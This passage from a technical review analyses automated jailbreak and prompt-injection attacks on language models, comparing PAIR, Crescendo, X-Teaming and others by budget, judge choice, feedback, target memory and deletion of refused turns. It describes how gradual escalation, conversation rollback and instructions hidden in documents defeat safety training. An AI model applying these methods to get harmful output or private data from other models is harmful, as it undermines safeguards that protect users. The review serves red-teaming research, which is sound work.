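The budgets were also only "roughly comparable", in the paper's words. PAIR could make exactly five calls. Crescendo had five turns and could delete one exchange, which allowed a sixth call. X-Teaming had five turns plus extra calls for any messages it rewrote.

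AutoDAN-Turbo's budget is the least clear. Its settings allow two rounds of up to two prompts each, plus a warm-up round, and the paper doesn't state whether the warm-up calls count toward the five. AutoDAN-Turbo can also reuse strategies discovered on earlier requests, so calls made for one request may help with the next. It may therefore have ranked first partly because of calls that the comparison doesn't count.

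### The same comparison with equal attackers

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran PAIR, tree search, Crescendo and PAP with the same pool of attacker models. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, covering 29 targets, with 50 HarmBench requests per pair. They first fine-tuned the 22 attacker models to remove their safety training, so that attacker refusals wouldn't distort the results.

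Each attack had nearly the same budget per request:

| Attack | How it used its calls | Total |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Five streams of five prompts | 25 |
| Tree of Attacks | Rounds of 7, 6, 6 and 6 prompts | 25 |
| Crescendo | Three conversations of eight rounds | 24 |
| PAP | 25 separate prompts, with no use of replies | 25 |

A judge that wasn't used in the attacks scored every reply afterwards, so a success could still count even if the attack's own judge had missed it.

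Tree search did best overall. Crescendo and PAP did worse than both tree search and PAIR, which suggests that conversation is a poor use of 24 target calls when the attackers are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues think Crescendo's strong results in its original paper came from using GPT-4 as the attacker.

They also report an exception: on more robust targets, Crescendo and PAP had the higher success rates. PAP holds no conversation and reads no replies, so neither target memory nor feedback can explain its success. The exception therefore doesn't show that hard targets require a conversation. In one figure caption, the researchers credit only PAP with an advantage on the better-defended models. The range of robust targets was also narrow. Because of the cost, the researchers didn't run Crescendo or PAP against commercial models, and the most robust open models they tested were early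 ones, Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B.

### Why Crescendo leads PAIR in one study and trails it in the other

Crescendo beat PAIR by 28.7% to 20.1% in He and colleagues' comparison, while Panfilov and colleagues found PAIR ahead. The results are compatible because the studies used different attackers, targets and budgets.

The attacker model matters a lot. Panfilov and colleagues found that the success rate depends closely on the gap in general ability between attacker and target, which they measured with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They define the gap as

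gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). For a typical target, the best of the four attacks then succeeds at a rate given by

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker that matches its target has a gap of zero, for which the formula predicts a success rate of 31%. Suppose both score 0.46, as the Qwen2.5-7B attacker does. Replacing the attacker with Qwen2.5-72B, which scores 0.62, raises the predicted success rate to 58% with the same attack and budget. GPT-4o wasn't one of the attackers in this study, so the formula can't correct He and colleagues' table exactly. But a difference of this size could easily account for Crescendo's lead of 8.5 points.

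Even swapping the attacker for another model of similar size affects the results. When *Fair ASR* replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B as the attacker, PAIR's average on JailbreakBench rose from 54.4% to 62.6%.

Crescendo's lead over PAIR also depends on the choice of targets. It comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5-7B, where Crescendo was ahead by 55.8% to 29.8%. PAIR was ahead on Llama 3.1 8B, despite its weaker attacker. Without Qwen2.5-7B, the two attacks would have had almost the same average, about 15%.

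The larger budget also gives PAIR more new starts than Crescendo. With five calls, PAIR has one stream and Crescendo has one conversation, but with about 25, PAIR can start afresh five times and Crescendo only three times. If new starts are worth more than long refinement, as PAIR's tests suggest, the larger budget should help PAIR more. This is a guess, because neither study varied the number of starts separately from the number of calls.

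### Cutting conversations from 50 exchanges to ten

Zhang and colleagues compared five conversation attacks with one another, using 159 HarmBench requests and four targets: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. They ran each attack first with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. They scored the results both with the attack's own judge and with three judges that all had to agree.

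These are the averages over the four targets:

| Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorAttack | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

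(Foot-in-the-Door starts with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden one in small steps. Zhang and colleagues call ActorAttack by its other name, ActorBreaker.)

The smaller budget hurt some attacks far more than others. With the attacks' own judges, ActorAttack lost 29 points, X-Teaming 23 and Chain of Attack 20, while Crescendo's rate barely changed. The attacks that rely on restarts or repeated backtracking lost the most.

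Which attack ranks first even depends on the budget. Under the three judges, X-Teaming led Crescendo by 12 points with 50 exchanges but trailed it by three with ten. At ten exchanges, Crescendo was ahead on three of the four targets, but X-Teaming was ahead on GPT-5, by 25.2% to 18.3%. In a test of 21 targets with a controlled budget and a single judge, Crescendo beat X-Teaming on 13 and lost on eight.

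An exchange is nearly the same as a target call, except perhaps in Chain of Attack. To decide whether to continue, that attack compares the target's latest reply with one the target gives without the earlier turns. The second reply takes another call, which the paper's definition of an exchange doesn't mention.

ActorAttack did much worse than Crescendo in these rankings, with ten exchanges, but comfortably beat it in He and colleagues' table, with about five calls. The targets, judges and software all differ, so it is hard to tell what caused the reversal, and an equal budget doesn't make an attack behave the same way in two implementations. He and colleagues let ActorAttack revise its plan during the conversation, which may have helped.

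### How the judge changes the ranking

The choice of judge affected some of Zhang and colleagues' results even more than the budget did. With 50 exchanges, Foot-in-the-Door fell from 85.9% under its own judge to 19.5% when all three judges had to agree, which moved it from second place to last.

Requiring judges to agree can only lower a success rate, but Crescendo lost just 7.5 points and X-Teaming 15.5. Foot-in-the-Door's own judge seems unusually lenient on it. Chain of Attack's judge is also fairly lenient on other attacks, but when Zhang and colleagues used each judge separately, it gave Foot-in-the-Door less than half the success rate that Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did.

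A lenient judge can also weaken an attack by ending it too early. If Foot-in-the-Door had continued, it might have gotten some replies that all three judges would have accepted. Re-scoring its finished conversations can't recover those successes, so 19.5% may understate what the attack could do with a better judge.

Changing the judge also reorders He and colleagues' comparison. They scored every attack with three judges:

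| Attack | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40.9% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| X-Teaming | 38.4% | 43.9% | 36.7% |
| ActorAttack | 36.6% | 38.3% | 41.2% |
| Crescendo | 28.7% | 36.4% | 23.8% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 25.8% | 23.8% | 36.3% |
| MUSE-A | 21.7% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| PAIR | 20.1% | 34.4% | 20.7% |

Whether the best attack in this comparison uses fresh prompts or a conversation depends on the judge. AutoDAN-Turbo comes first under the HarmBench classifier, ties with X-Teaming under Llama Guard 4, and comes fourth under GPT-4o, where ActorAttack leads. Crescendo's lead over PAIR shrinks from 8.5 points under the HarmBench classifier to about two under Llama Guard 4.

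Two results hold regardless of which judge is used. On gpt-oss-20b, ActorAttack and X-Teaming did much better than the single-prompt attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR beat Crescendo.

The results in *Fair ASR* contain a similar anomaly. Tree search against gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56% of JailbreakBench requests within 100 calls when Llama Guard 4 was the judge, but on 60% within 20 calls when GPT-4o was the judge. A smaller budget can't raise a success rate, so the difference must come from the judge or from chance. The comparison between the older and newer targets also used different judges, so its results may partly reflect that change.

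### Better scores don't produce better prompts

The judge that scores replies during an attack decides whether the attack has succeeded and also provides feedback. If an attacker learns from those scores, more accurate scores should help it write better prompts.

Panfilov and colleagues tested this by running PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and a range of judges. More capable judges agreed more closely with the neutral judge, and the prompts they ranked highest succeeded more often. But PAIR's success rate within 25 calls stayed nearly constant, so more accurate scores helped PAIR pick out its best prompt without helping it write better ones.

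This result fits the earlier finding that tree search did as well on GPT-4-Turbo with yes-or-no scores as with ratings from 1 to 10. It leaves open whether the text of the replies helps, since the attackers could still read the replies. Both attackers were fairly weak, and a stronger model might make better use of an accurate score.

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that expensive judges are unnecessary inside the attack. That holds for their set-up, where every attack used its full budget and the neutral judge checked all the replies, but not for an attack that stops when its own judge reports a success. Tree search showed this when it failed with GPT-3.5 as its judge.

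### Swapping the parts of conversation attacks

Zhang and colleagues divided each conversation attack into modules to find out which part matters most. One module writes the messages, another revises a message that has failed, and a third decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. They started with Crescendo and replaced its modules one at a time with those of other attacks, keeping the best combination at each stage.

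The module that writes the messages made the biggest difference. Replacing Crescendo's version with any other attack's substantially lowered the success rate. Changing how the attack revised messages or decided what to do next had a smaller effect. This suggests that the quality of the messages matters more than the rules for retrying them. The experiments tested the modules in a fixed order and didn't cover every combination, so a module's measured effect may depend on what it was paired with.

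Another experiment tested whether an attacker needs varied plans. X-Teaming writes a different plan for each conversation. Crescendo follows one general strategy, but randomness in its attacker makes the conversations differ. Both used the same other modules and had up to 15 full runs at each request. Within the first few runs, Crescendo succeeded on most of the requests it would ever break. X-Teaming needed more runs, but the two ended with similar success rates.

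The plans made the openings more varied. On GPT-4o, the average similarity between the first messages of different runs was 0.77 for X-Teaming and 0.81 for Crescendo, where 1 means identical in meaning. Over all turns, the figures were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.82, so conversations that start from different plans seem to drift toward the same few approaches. In this test, repeating one good conversation strategy was about as effective as generating new ones, which makes repeated sampling a strong baseline for conversations as well as for single prompts.

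The comparison most relevant to feedback is between attacks that write each message during the conversation (Crescendo and X-Teaming) and attacks that write their messages in advance (Chain of Attack, ActorAttack and Foot-in-the-Door). Under the strictest test, with ten exchanges and three judges, the two that write during the conversation had the highest success rates, 48.8% and 45.8%, compared with 32.7% for the best of the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these two attacks may make better use of the target's replies.

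Their comparison can't establish this, because the attacks also differ in their instructions, examples and general approach. Crescendo's message-writer might still beat the others if it had to write every message before the conversation began. The three attacks that plan ahead also use the target's replies. All of them can revise a message when the conversation goes badly, and Chain of Attack and ActorAttack base the new wording on what the target just said. The 13-point gap between Chain of Attack and X-Teaming is therefore between two attacks that both use feedback, though one uses it more often.

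## Experiments that switch memory and feedback on and off

Comparing PAIR with Crescendo can't isolate the effect of memory or feedback, because the two attacks also differ in their instructions, examples and scoring. A cleaner experiment takes one attack and changes only the memory of either the attacker or the target. Jain and colleagues tried this with both the attacker and the target.

### The benchmark

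In each of their 21 scenarios, the target has a job, the attacker writes part of the material the target works on, and a program can check the output to see whether the attack succeeded. In one scenario, the target decides whether a conference should accept a paper. The attacker writes the authors' rebuttal and succeeds if the target accepts the paper even though its scores are too low. In another, the target is a coding assistant with a previous user's password in its context, and the attacker tries to get the password.

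Eleven scenarios involve indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a document that the target must process. Six involve leaks of private data, and the other four cover unsafe output, unapproved software and leaks of the target's own instructions. None involves requests for the kind of harmful content that HarmBench and AdvBench cover.

By default, the attacker sends each prompt to a fresh session of the target but keeps its earlier prompts, the replies and the results of the automatic check, so this is fresh-prompt search. Each attack, which Jain and colleagues call a battle, ends at the first success or after 15 rounds, and each round uses one target call.

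Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, giving nine pairings. Each pairing played five battles in each of the 21 scenarios, for 945 battles in total. The table shows how many succeeded within a given number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
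| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

### Why the rise over 15 rounds is ambiguous

The extra tries alone could explain some of this rise. Only three of the 945 opening prompts succeeded. At that rate, 15 independent tries would succeed in at most 4.7% of battles, well below the actual 11.4%. But three successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, in which case 15 tries could succeed in up to 13% of battles.

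The timing of the successes is more informative. In rounds 2 and 3, about 1.7% of prompts succeeded, roughly five times the rate in round 1. After round 3, the rate dropped below 1% per round. Under plain repetition the rate should stay level or fall from the start, so the early rise suggests that the second and third prompts were probably better than the first. This doesn't show that the attacker learned from the replies, because it may have opened with a cautious probe and saved its real attempt for later, which it could do without reading them.

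### Hiding the attacker's history

To test learning directly, Jain and colleagues ran some battles in which the attacker could see neither its earlier prompts nor the replies. The target started fresh in every round, and both versions of the attacker had 15 rounds. The attacker won 13 of 36 battles with its history and none of 36 without it.

This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00007). The number of tries can't explain it either, because the battles without history ran to as many as 540 target calls with no success. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but without them the gap is still large, at 11 against 0.

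However, this result comes from only three scenarios and two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which served as both attackers and targets. As attackers with history, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won only two of 18. GPT-5.4 won none without history, but a difference of two wins is too small to show that history helped it at all. Opus was also the strongest attacker in the main experiment, with 53 wins, compared with 38 for Gemini and 17 for GPT-5.4.

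The control also hid several things at once: the target's replies, the attacker's own earlier prompts, and any sign that it had already made an attempt. The attacker was effectively writing an opening prompt 15 times, and may have written nearly the same one each time. Since hiding only the replies made almost no difference in Bayoumi and colleagues' test, much of the value of history here could come from the attacker's record of its own attempts.

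A replay experiment hints that the attacks were nonetheless fitted to their targets. Jain and colleagues took the prompts from 62 successful battles and sent them again, unchanged, to fresh sessions of all three models. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials against the other two. The prompts that PAIR found against GPT-4 transferred much more easily.

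However, the three models have different weak spots, which would limit transfer even if the attacker never read a reply. In the paper-review scenario, for example, Gemini sometimes accepted forged review scores, while Opus never did. Transfer also depended on direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials against Gemini, but sequences that had beaten Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4.

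### Removing one kind of feedback at a time

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) separately removed different parts of the attacker's information. Their targets are agents that use software tools to carry out tasks such as shopping or banking. The attacker plants instructions in the text the tools return, up to three times per task in this test. The target keeps the whole task in its context, so this is in-conversation adaptation, although the attacker writes into documents instead of chatting.

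Before each injection, the attacker normally receives a record of what the target has visibly done so far, its own earlier injections, and a note that they haven't worked. The attacker and the target were both versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The attacker was trained with reinforcement learning, and the target had no extra safety training. Each condition covered the same 1,187 cases.

| What the attacker sees | Successes | Success rate |
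|---|---|---|
| Everything | 460 | 38.75% |
| Everything except the target's latest behavior | 437 | 36.82% |
| A history taken from other tasks | 427 | 35.97% |
| Everything except its own earlier attempts | 425 | 35.80% |
| No history and no record of the target's actions | 351 | 29.57% |

Hiding everything lowered the attacker's score by 9.2 points, far more than chance would explain with this many cases. Hiding only the earlier attempts, or only the target's latest behavior, lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Differences that small could be due to chance, although a paired comparison of the individual cases might show otherwise.

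The most surprising result is that the attacker did 6.4 points better with shuffled history than with no feedback, even though a record of some other task shouldn't reveal anything about how this target is responding. This may be because the message after each failure also tells the attacker to try a completely different approach, which could make its attempts more varied even when the history is wrong. Only the remaining 2.8 points clearly depend on the history being about the current task.

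The condition with no feedback also removes information the attacker could use before its first injection. The record of the target's actions shows what the target is working on, and therefore what kind of text would fit in. In a separate run with only one injection allowed, an attacker that could see this record succeeded in 28.6% of cases. With three injections but no record, the success rate was 29.6%, so two extra tries roughly made up for not being able to see the task.

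The attacker had also trained with full feedback, so hiding the feedback put it in an unfamiliar situation. An attacker trained to work without feedback might lose less, as SEMA's planned conversations suggest. The 9.2 points are better read as an upper estimate of what this attacker gained by learning from its failures.

Feedback also helps little when almost every attack fails. The study's main purpose was to train a more robust target. The same attacker succeeded against the finished version in at most 0.17% of cases, whether it could make one injection or as many as the task allowed.

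Feedback may help most when the attacker's prior knowledge is out of date. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies an attacker that picks from a fixed library of attacks. It can use past success rates, a language model's assessment of which attack fits, or the results of its earlier queries. The query results were particularly useful when the past success rates came from another setting and were out of date. This agrees with *SEMA-Auto*, where reading replies helped far more against an unfamiliar target than against the one used in training.

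### Giving the target a memory

Jain and colleagues' second control varied whether the target kept earlier rounds in its context. It did in half of the battles, and in the other half it started fresh every round, as usual.

The experiment also varied the attacker's instructions. One version told the attacker that every prompt would go to a new session, and the other told it that the target would remember the dialogue. Each version ran against targets with and without memory of the dialogue, so the attacker had a false description of its situation in half of the battles. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The tests covered three scenarios and three targets, with 54 battles in each condition.

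| Attacker's instructions | Fresh target | Target that remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for separate sessions | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 17 of 54 (31.5%) |
| Written for one dialogue | 2 of 54 (3.7%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

In the top row, giving the target a memory while holding the attacker's instructions fixed reduced the success rate by 26 points (p = 0.01). The drop from 31 successes to 8 can't be attributed to memory alone, because the attacker's instructions also changed.

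The bottom row also changes only the target's memory, but the result is reversed. With instructions written for a dialogue, the attacker succeeded 8 times against a target that remembered earlier turns and 2 times against one that didn't. This is weak evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time (p = 0.09). The gap could also arise if the attacker's messages referred to earlier turns, which a fresh target can't see.

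The attacker's instructions mattered more than the target's memory. Against a fresh target, switching from the separate-session instructions to the dialogue instructions reduced the successes from 31 to 2. Against a target with memory, the dialogue instructions described the situation accurately but still produced only 8 successes, compared with 17 for the separate-session instructions. An attacker free to choose would therefore use the separate-session instructions in both cases, and would succeed 57.4% of the time against a fresh target and 31.5% against one with memory. The dialogue instructions may just have been poor, and better ones could narrow or reverse that gap.

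Almost all of the 26-point drop comes from one scenario. The target has to extract action items from a meeting transcript, and the attacker, which writes part of the transcript, tries to get a particular account number into the list. The attacker won 13 of 18 battles against a fresh target and 1 of 18 against one that remembered. In the other two scenarios combined, it won 18 of 36 against a fresh target and 16 of 36 against one that remembered, which is little sign of an effect.

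The experiment also provides little evidence about attacks like Crescendo. Its scenarios involve planted text and leaked data, and in two of the three the attacker writes into a document instead of talking to the target, so there is little conversation to build on.

### When a target's memory helps it

A target with memory can detect repeated attempts. Suppose a customer tells the shop's bot that they are a subscriber, then a student, then an employee, and asks for the discount code each time. Each story might be believable in a separate session, but in a single session the bot can detect that they contradict each other. The meeting scenario may work in the same way, since several earlier versions of one transcript are good grounds for doubting the next. The earlier refusals also stay in the context, which can make another refusal more likely.

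Once the target has started to cooperate, its earlier answers can instead make it easier to attack, and Crescendo relies on this. The clearest sign of this effect in Jain and colleagues' results comes from the paper-review scenario with Gemini as the target. With dialogue instructions, the attacker won none of six battles against Gemini without memory and four of six against Gemini with memory. Six battles per condition are too few to support a firm conclusion, but this cell accounts for four of the six extra successes in the bottom row.

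Memory of earlier turns probably helps the target most when every message is a complete attempt at the same forbidden request, because earlier attempts make later ones easier to recognize. It probably helps the attacker most when the request can be split into harmless-looking steps, and when the target's answers supply material for the next step. Being able to delete failed turns gives the attacker a further advantage, because the target then sees only the turns that worked.

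### Deleting the target's memory of failed turns

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that last condition. In its attack, a judge scores each reply by how far the target has moved toward the forbidden answer. If the score isn't higher than the best so far, the program deletes the exchange from the target's context and retries, up to a set limit. This goes further than Crescendo, which deletes only refusals.

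The attacker works from a short summary of what it has tried, what failed and why, rather than from the full transcript. A second model writes this summary and includes the deleted turns, so the attacker has information about exchanges that are no longer in the target's context.

Each run could make up to 20 target calls, including calls for turns that were later deleted. The researchers report ASR@5, but the 5 counts runs, so the real limit is 100 target calls per request. They compared four versions:

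| Version | Target keeps failed turns | Attacker remembers failed turns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | No | Yes, in the summary | 51.1% |
| Transcript with explanations | No | Yes, through the judge's explanations | 48.3% |
| Deletion without memory | No | No | 36.1% |
| No deletion | Yes | Yes, in the summary | 35.6% |

The two middle rows are the cleanest test of feedback within a conversation. In both, the attacker reads the transcript and the program deletes failed turns from it. The only difference is that one attacker also receives the judge's explanation of what went wrong. Without that explanation, the attacker sees the same conversation as before the failure, so its next message is another sample. The explanation raised the success rate by 12 points. Repeated sampling can't account for this gain, because both attackers had the same limit on target calls.

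Comparing the first and last rows shows the effect of the target's memory. The attacker had the same kind of summary in both, but the success rate was 15.5 points lower when the target kept the failed turns. This agrees with Crescendo's test of deletions. Some of the difference may come from clutter, because the version without deletions also keeps harmless turns that made no progress.

These figures are less precise than they look. Each is an equally weighted average of the success rate on HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and the success rate on the 15 tasks from the Crescendo paper against Llama 3 8B, so one of those 15 tasks moves the average by 3.3 points. The difference between the first two versions is smaller than that, and the 12-point gain from explanations could come from as few as four tasks. The paper's discussion also gives the effect of the attacker's memory as 20 points, while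 its table shows 15.

The full method beat Crescendo by a much larger margin, but that comparison is less informative. With the stronger of two attacker models, Crescendo succeeded on only 2 to 7% of HarmBench requests in five runs. It did far better in *SEMA-Auto* with a single attempt per request, though with different targets and a different judge. Crescendo's attacker also already remembers refusals that the target doesn't.

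### What the judge's score contributes

The judge's score determines which turns to delete, but Novikova and colleagues found that it was a poor guide to whether a conversation would later succeed. On HarmBench, conversations that had moved out of the lowest fifth of the scale were two to five times as likely to succeed at a later turn, but further increases added little. On the Crescendo tasks, the score predicted later success about as well as chance.

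High scores could stall the attack. Once a conversation reached 80 out of 100 without succeeding, almost no new turn could beat that score, so the program used its remaining retries on turns that it then deleted. Only 8.7% of these conversations succeeded, compared with 18.8% of those that peaked between 40 and 60.

About half of all turns ended in deletion, and only 15 to 21% of deletions led directly to a turn the program kept. The score works as a rough filter for whether the target is engaging at all. That fits earlier results from PAIR and tree search, where more detailed or more accurate scores didn't produce better attacks. Here, the improvement seems to have come from the written explanation.

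### Rolling back X-Teaming's conversations

*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) lets a separate language model, DeepSeek V3.2, control the conversation history. DeepSeek runs an existing attack and decides after each reply whether to keep the exchange, delete it or go back to an earlier point. The experiment targeted Llama 3.1 8B with 200 HarmBench requests, allowing up to seven turns and up to three retries per turn.

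Under this arrangement, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 65.0% to 76.0%. The new version succeeded on 47 requests where the original had failed, and failed on 25 where the original had succeeded. In 36 of the 47, the model deleted part of the conversation before succeeding. Dou and Yang conclude that failed attempts left in the transcript make the target more resistant, and that removing them explains the gain.

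That is plausible, given the other results on deletion, but this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. The new version also uses a different model to make the decisions, and there is no run of it with deletion switched off. The figure of 36 out of 47 is hard to interpret without knowing how often deletions happened in conversations that failed. If nearly every difficult conversation included one, most late successes would follow a deletion even if deleting did nothing.

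The improvement is also less certain than Dou and Yang report. They give p < 0.001, but a standard paired test on the 47 and 25 requests gives about 0.01. When they ran Crescendo in the same way, its success rate was 91.0%, compared with 87.5% in PyRIT, an existing red-teaming toolkit. This difference could be due to chance.

Both studies assume that the attacker can edit the conversation history, but a chat service that stores the conversation itself can prevent this. Novikova and colleagues suggest that providers could keep their own record of refused or abandoned exchanges, including those the attacker tried to erase, and make it available to the model or to a monitor.

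### More detailed feedback under a fixed budget

If explanations help more than scores, an attack with a more informative judge should need fewer target calls. *Diagnose Before You Refine* compares JSB, an attack built on this idea, with PAIR, Tree of Attacks and AutoDAN-Turbo. All four use fresh-prompt search.

JSB's judge rates each reply's relevance, specificity and completeness, and classifies how the reply treats the request (for example, refusing, complying or deflecting). The program combines this classification with the specificity rating into a score, and uses all four judgments to choose a short diagnosis, such as that the reply was too general. The attacker receives the score and the diagnosis but not the separate ratings. It also receives an instruction to keep refining its approach or switch to another from a fixed list.

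All four attacks used the same attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, and an independent judge scored the results. These are the success rates on 100 AdvBench requests with ten target calls each:

| Attack | Average of five open models | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSB | 84.4% | 66% | 78% | 19% |
| Tree of Attacks | 72.6% | 62% | 67% | 15% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.6% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
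| PAIR | 58.8% | 22% | 39% | 2% |

JSB also led at 5, 20 and 40 calls on every target, but its lead appeared too early for feedback to be the main cause. At five calls, it was already 12 to 14 points ahead of the strongest rival on three of the open models. JSB runs six searches in parallel. If they take turns, the first five calls all test opening prompts that the attacker wrote before seeing any reply.

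The same problem is worse for PAIR, which ran as 30 parallel streams but was compared on only its first ten calls. If the streams advance together, those ten calls are all opening prompts, so PAIR could not have used any feedback.

JSB has two other advantages that could explain an early lead. Each of its searches starts with one of four strategies, which makes the opening prompts more varied. It may also be better at choosing which prompt to submit. When no reply is good enough to stop the search, each attack submits the prompt that its own judge rated highest, and the independent judge scores only that prompt. A more accurate judge would improve this choice even if the attacker learned nothing from the judge, as Panfilov and colleagues found with PAIR.

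Later calls, where feedback could matter more, added little on the open models. JSB's average rose from 84.4% at ten calls to 86.8% at 40. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target, it rose from 14% at five calls to 31% at 40, while tree search reached 25%. Either extra tries or better diagnoses could explain that rise.

JSB's success rate fell much less than those of tree search and PAIR when the attacker was weaker. With Vicuna-13B in place of Mixtral, JSB's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86% to 78%, while tree search fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR from 57% to 37%. Explicit advice may help more when the attacker is bad at working out why a prompt failed. But the fixed list of strategies could also explain JSB's smaller drop, and the study includes no version of JSB with the strategies but without the diagnosis.

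## Which parts of a conversation matter

A conversation can succeed where a single prompt fails for several reasons. The attacker may have adapted well to the target's replies. The earlier turns may have made the request look ordinary, whoever wrote them. Or the target's own earlier answers may influence it especially strongly, because language models tend to continue what they have started. In the shop example, the bot might give out the code because the attacker picked up its remark about a spring offer, because four messages about discounts make a fifth seem routine, or because the bot has already told the customer that they qualify.

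In the experiments in the previous section, researchers ran new attacks under changed conditions. They can also take a finished conversation, change one part of it and check whether the last request still works.

### Crescendo with turns removed

Russinovich and colleagues did this on Llama-2 70B with a short Crescendo conversation that had a mild goal, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The attacker asks about the general topic in the first message and about the particular word in the second. In the third, the attacker requests the paragraph, referring back to the word without naming it.

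The researchers used the probability that Llama-2's reply would start with "Sure" as the success rate, instead of having a judge assess full replies. Llama-2 usually starts a compliant reply with "Sure" and a refusal with "I".

| Messages sent | Probability that the last one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, then second | 99.99% |
| Second, then third | 17.3% |
| First, second, then third | 99.9% |
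| First, second, then a third that names the word | Under 1% |

The first message makes a large difference to whether the second and third work. Even when the target has already complied with the second, the third rarely works without the first.

Russinovich and colleagues take the last row as evidence that referring to the target's own output works better than stating the task. But the attacker's second message already contained the word, so the third message could just as well be referring to the attacker's text. Llama-2 may also be more likely to refuse whenever the latest message contains the word. The test therefore doesn't show that it matters who wrote the earlier text.

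Each of these percentages is also only the probability of one opening word, in one conversation, on one model. A reply that starts with "Sure" can still be harmless.

The researchers then took the target's reply to the second message and added it to the context one sentence at a time. The probability of "Sure" generally rose with each sentence, except when a sentence noted that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still reached 100% without it. Removing other influential sentences gave similar results. No single sentence was essential, which suggests that the effects of related text accumulate.

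In another test, which didn't use dialogue, the researchers started with a friendly sentence, added increasingly angry ones that they had written themselves, and measured how likely the model was to continue with profanity. The probability rose as the text got angrier, so context can evidently make profanity more likely even when the model didn't write any of it.

### Deleting one exchange at a time

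He and colleagues ran a larger version of the turn-removal test. In finished attacks, they replaced one earlier exchange at a time with a note that a round of dialogue was missing. They kept the rest of the conversation, including the attacker's last message, and had the target write a new final reply.

In successful attacks, 47.1% of the earlier exchanges were necessary, meaning that the final reply became safe without them. In failed attacks, deleting an exchange made the attack succeed only 5.9% of the time. Deletion helped more in the previous section, where attackers could write new messages after each deletion, whereas here the last message stayed the same.

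Deleting exchanges one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. Suppose the attacker has two friendly exchanges with the shop's bot about current offers, and either one is enough to make the final request work. Deleting either one leaves the other in place, so the test classifies both as redundant, even though deleting both would make the attack fail. The sentences in Llama-2's reply substituted for each other in much the same way. An attacker therefore could not necessarily cut 52.9% of the exchanges and still succeed.

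The test can also overstate how much an exchange matters. If the last message refers to something in the deleted exchange, that message may fail just because it no longer makes sense. But the target generated its later replies with the deleted exchange in context, so some of the deleted content may remain in them.

A complete test would delete every combination of exchanges. With four earlier exchanges, that means testing 16 versions of the conversation, including the original, whereas He and colleagues' method tries four deletions. The results of the complete test could be used to calculate Shapley values, a game theory measure that divides credit by averaging each exchange's contribution over every order in which the exchanges could be added. In the shop example, each friendly exchange would get half the credit for making the last request work. He and colleagues acknowledge that their test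 doesn't give these values, and they use it as an approximation for training their attacker.

The effect of a turn also depends on the target. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

### Keeping only the last messages

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed several turns at once, always starting from the beginning. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation and let the target answer each of them afresh. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original result:

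H = min{k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε}

Here v is the judge's score for the original attack, ṽₖ is the score when the attacker sends only the last k messages, and ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as recovery.

Across 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B, the horizon averaged 51% of the conversation, or about 2.6 of the five messages. In one attack, the last message alone scored 4 out of 5, and the last two together scored 5. TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, showed a similar pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. In two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming's successes and 64% of TROJail's.

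This method handles early turns that substitute for each other better, because it removes them together. But it can't detect a redundant turn in the middle of the turns it keeps. The horizon also depends on the judge and on chance. The researchers seem to have replayed each length only once, so a single lucky reply can make the horizon look shorter than it is. If no replay reaches the original score, the horizon is undefined.

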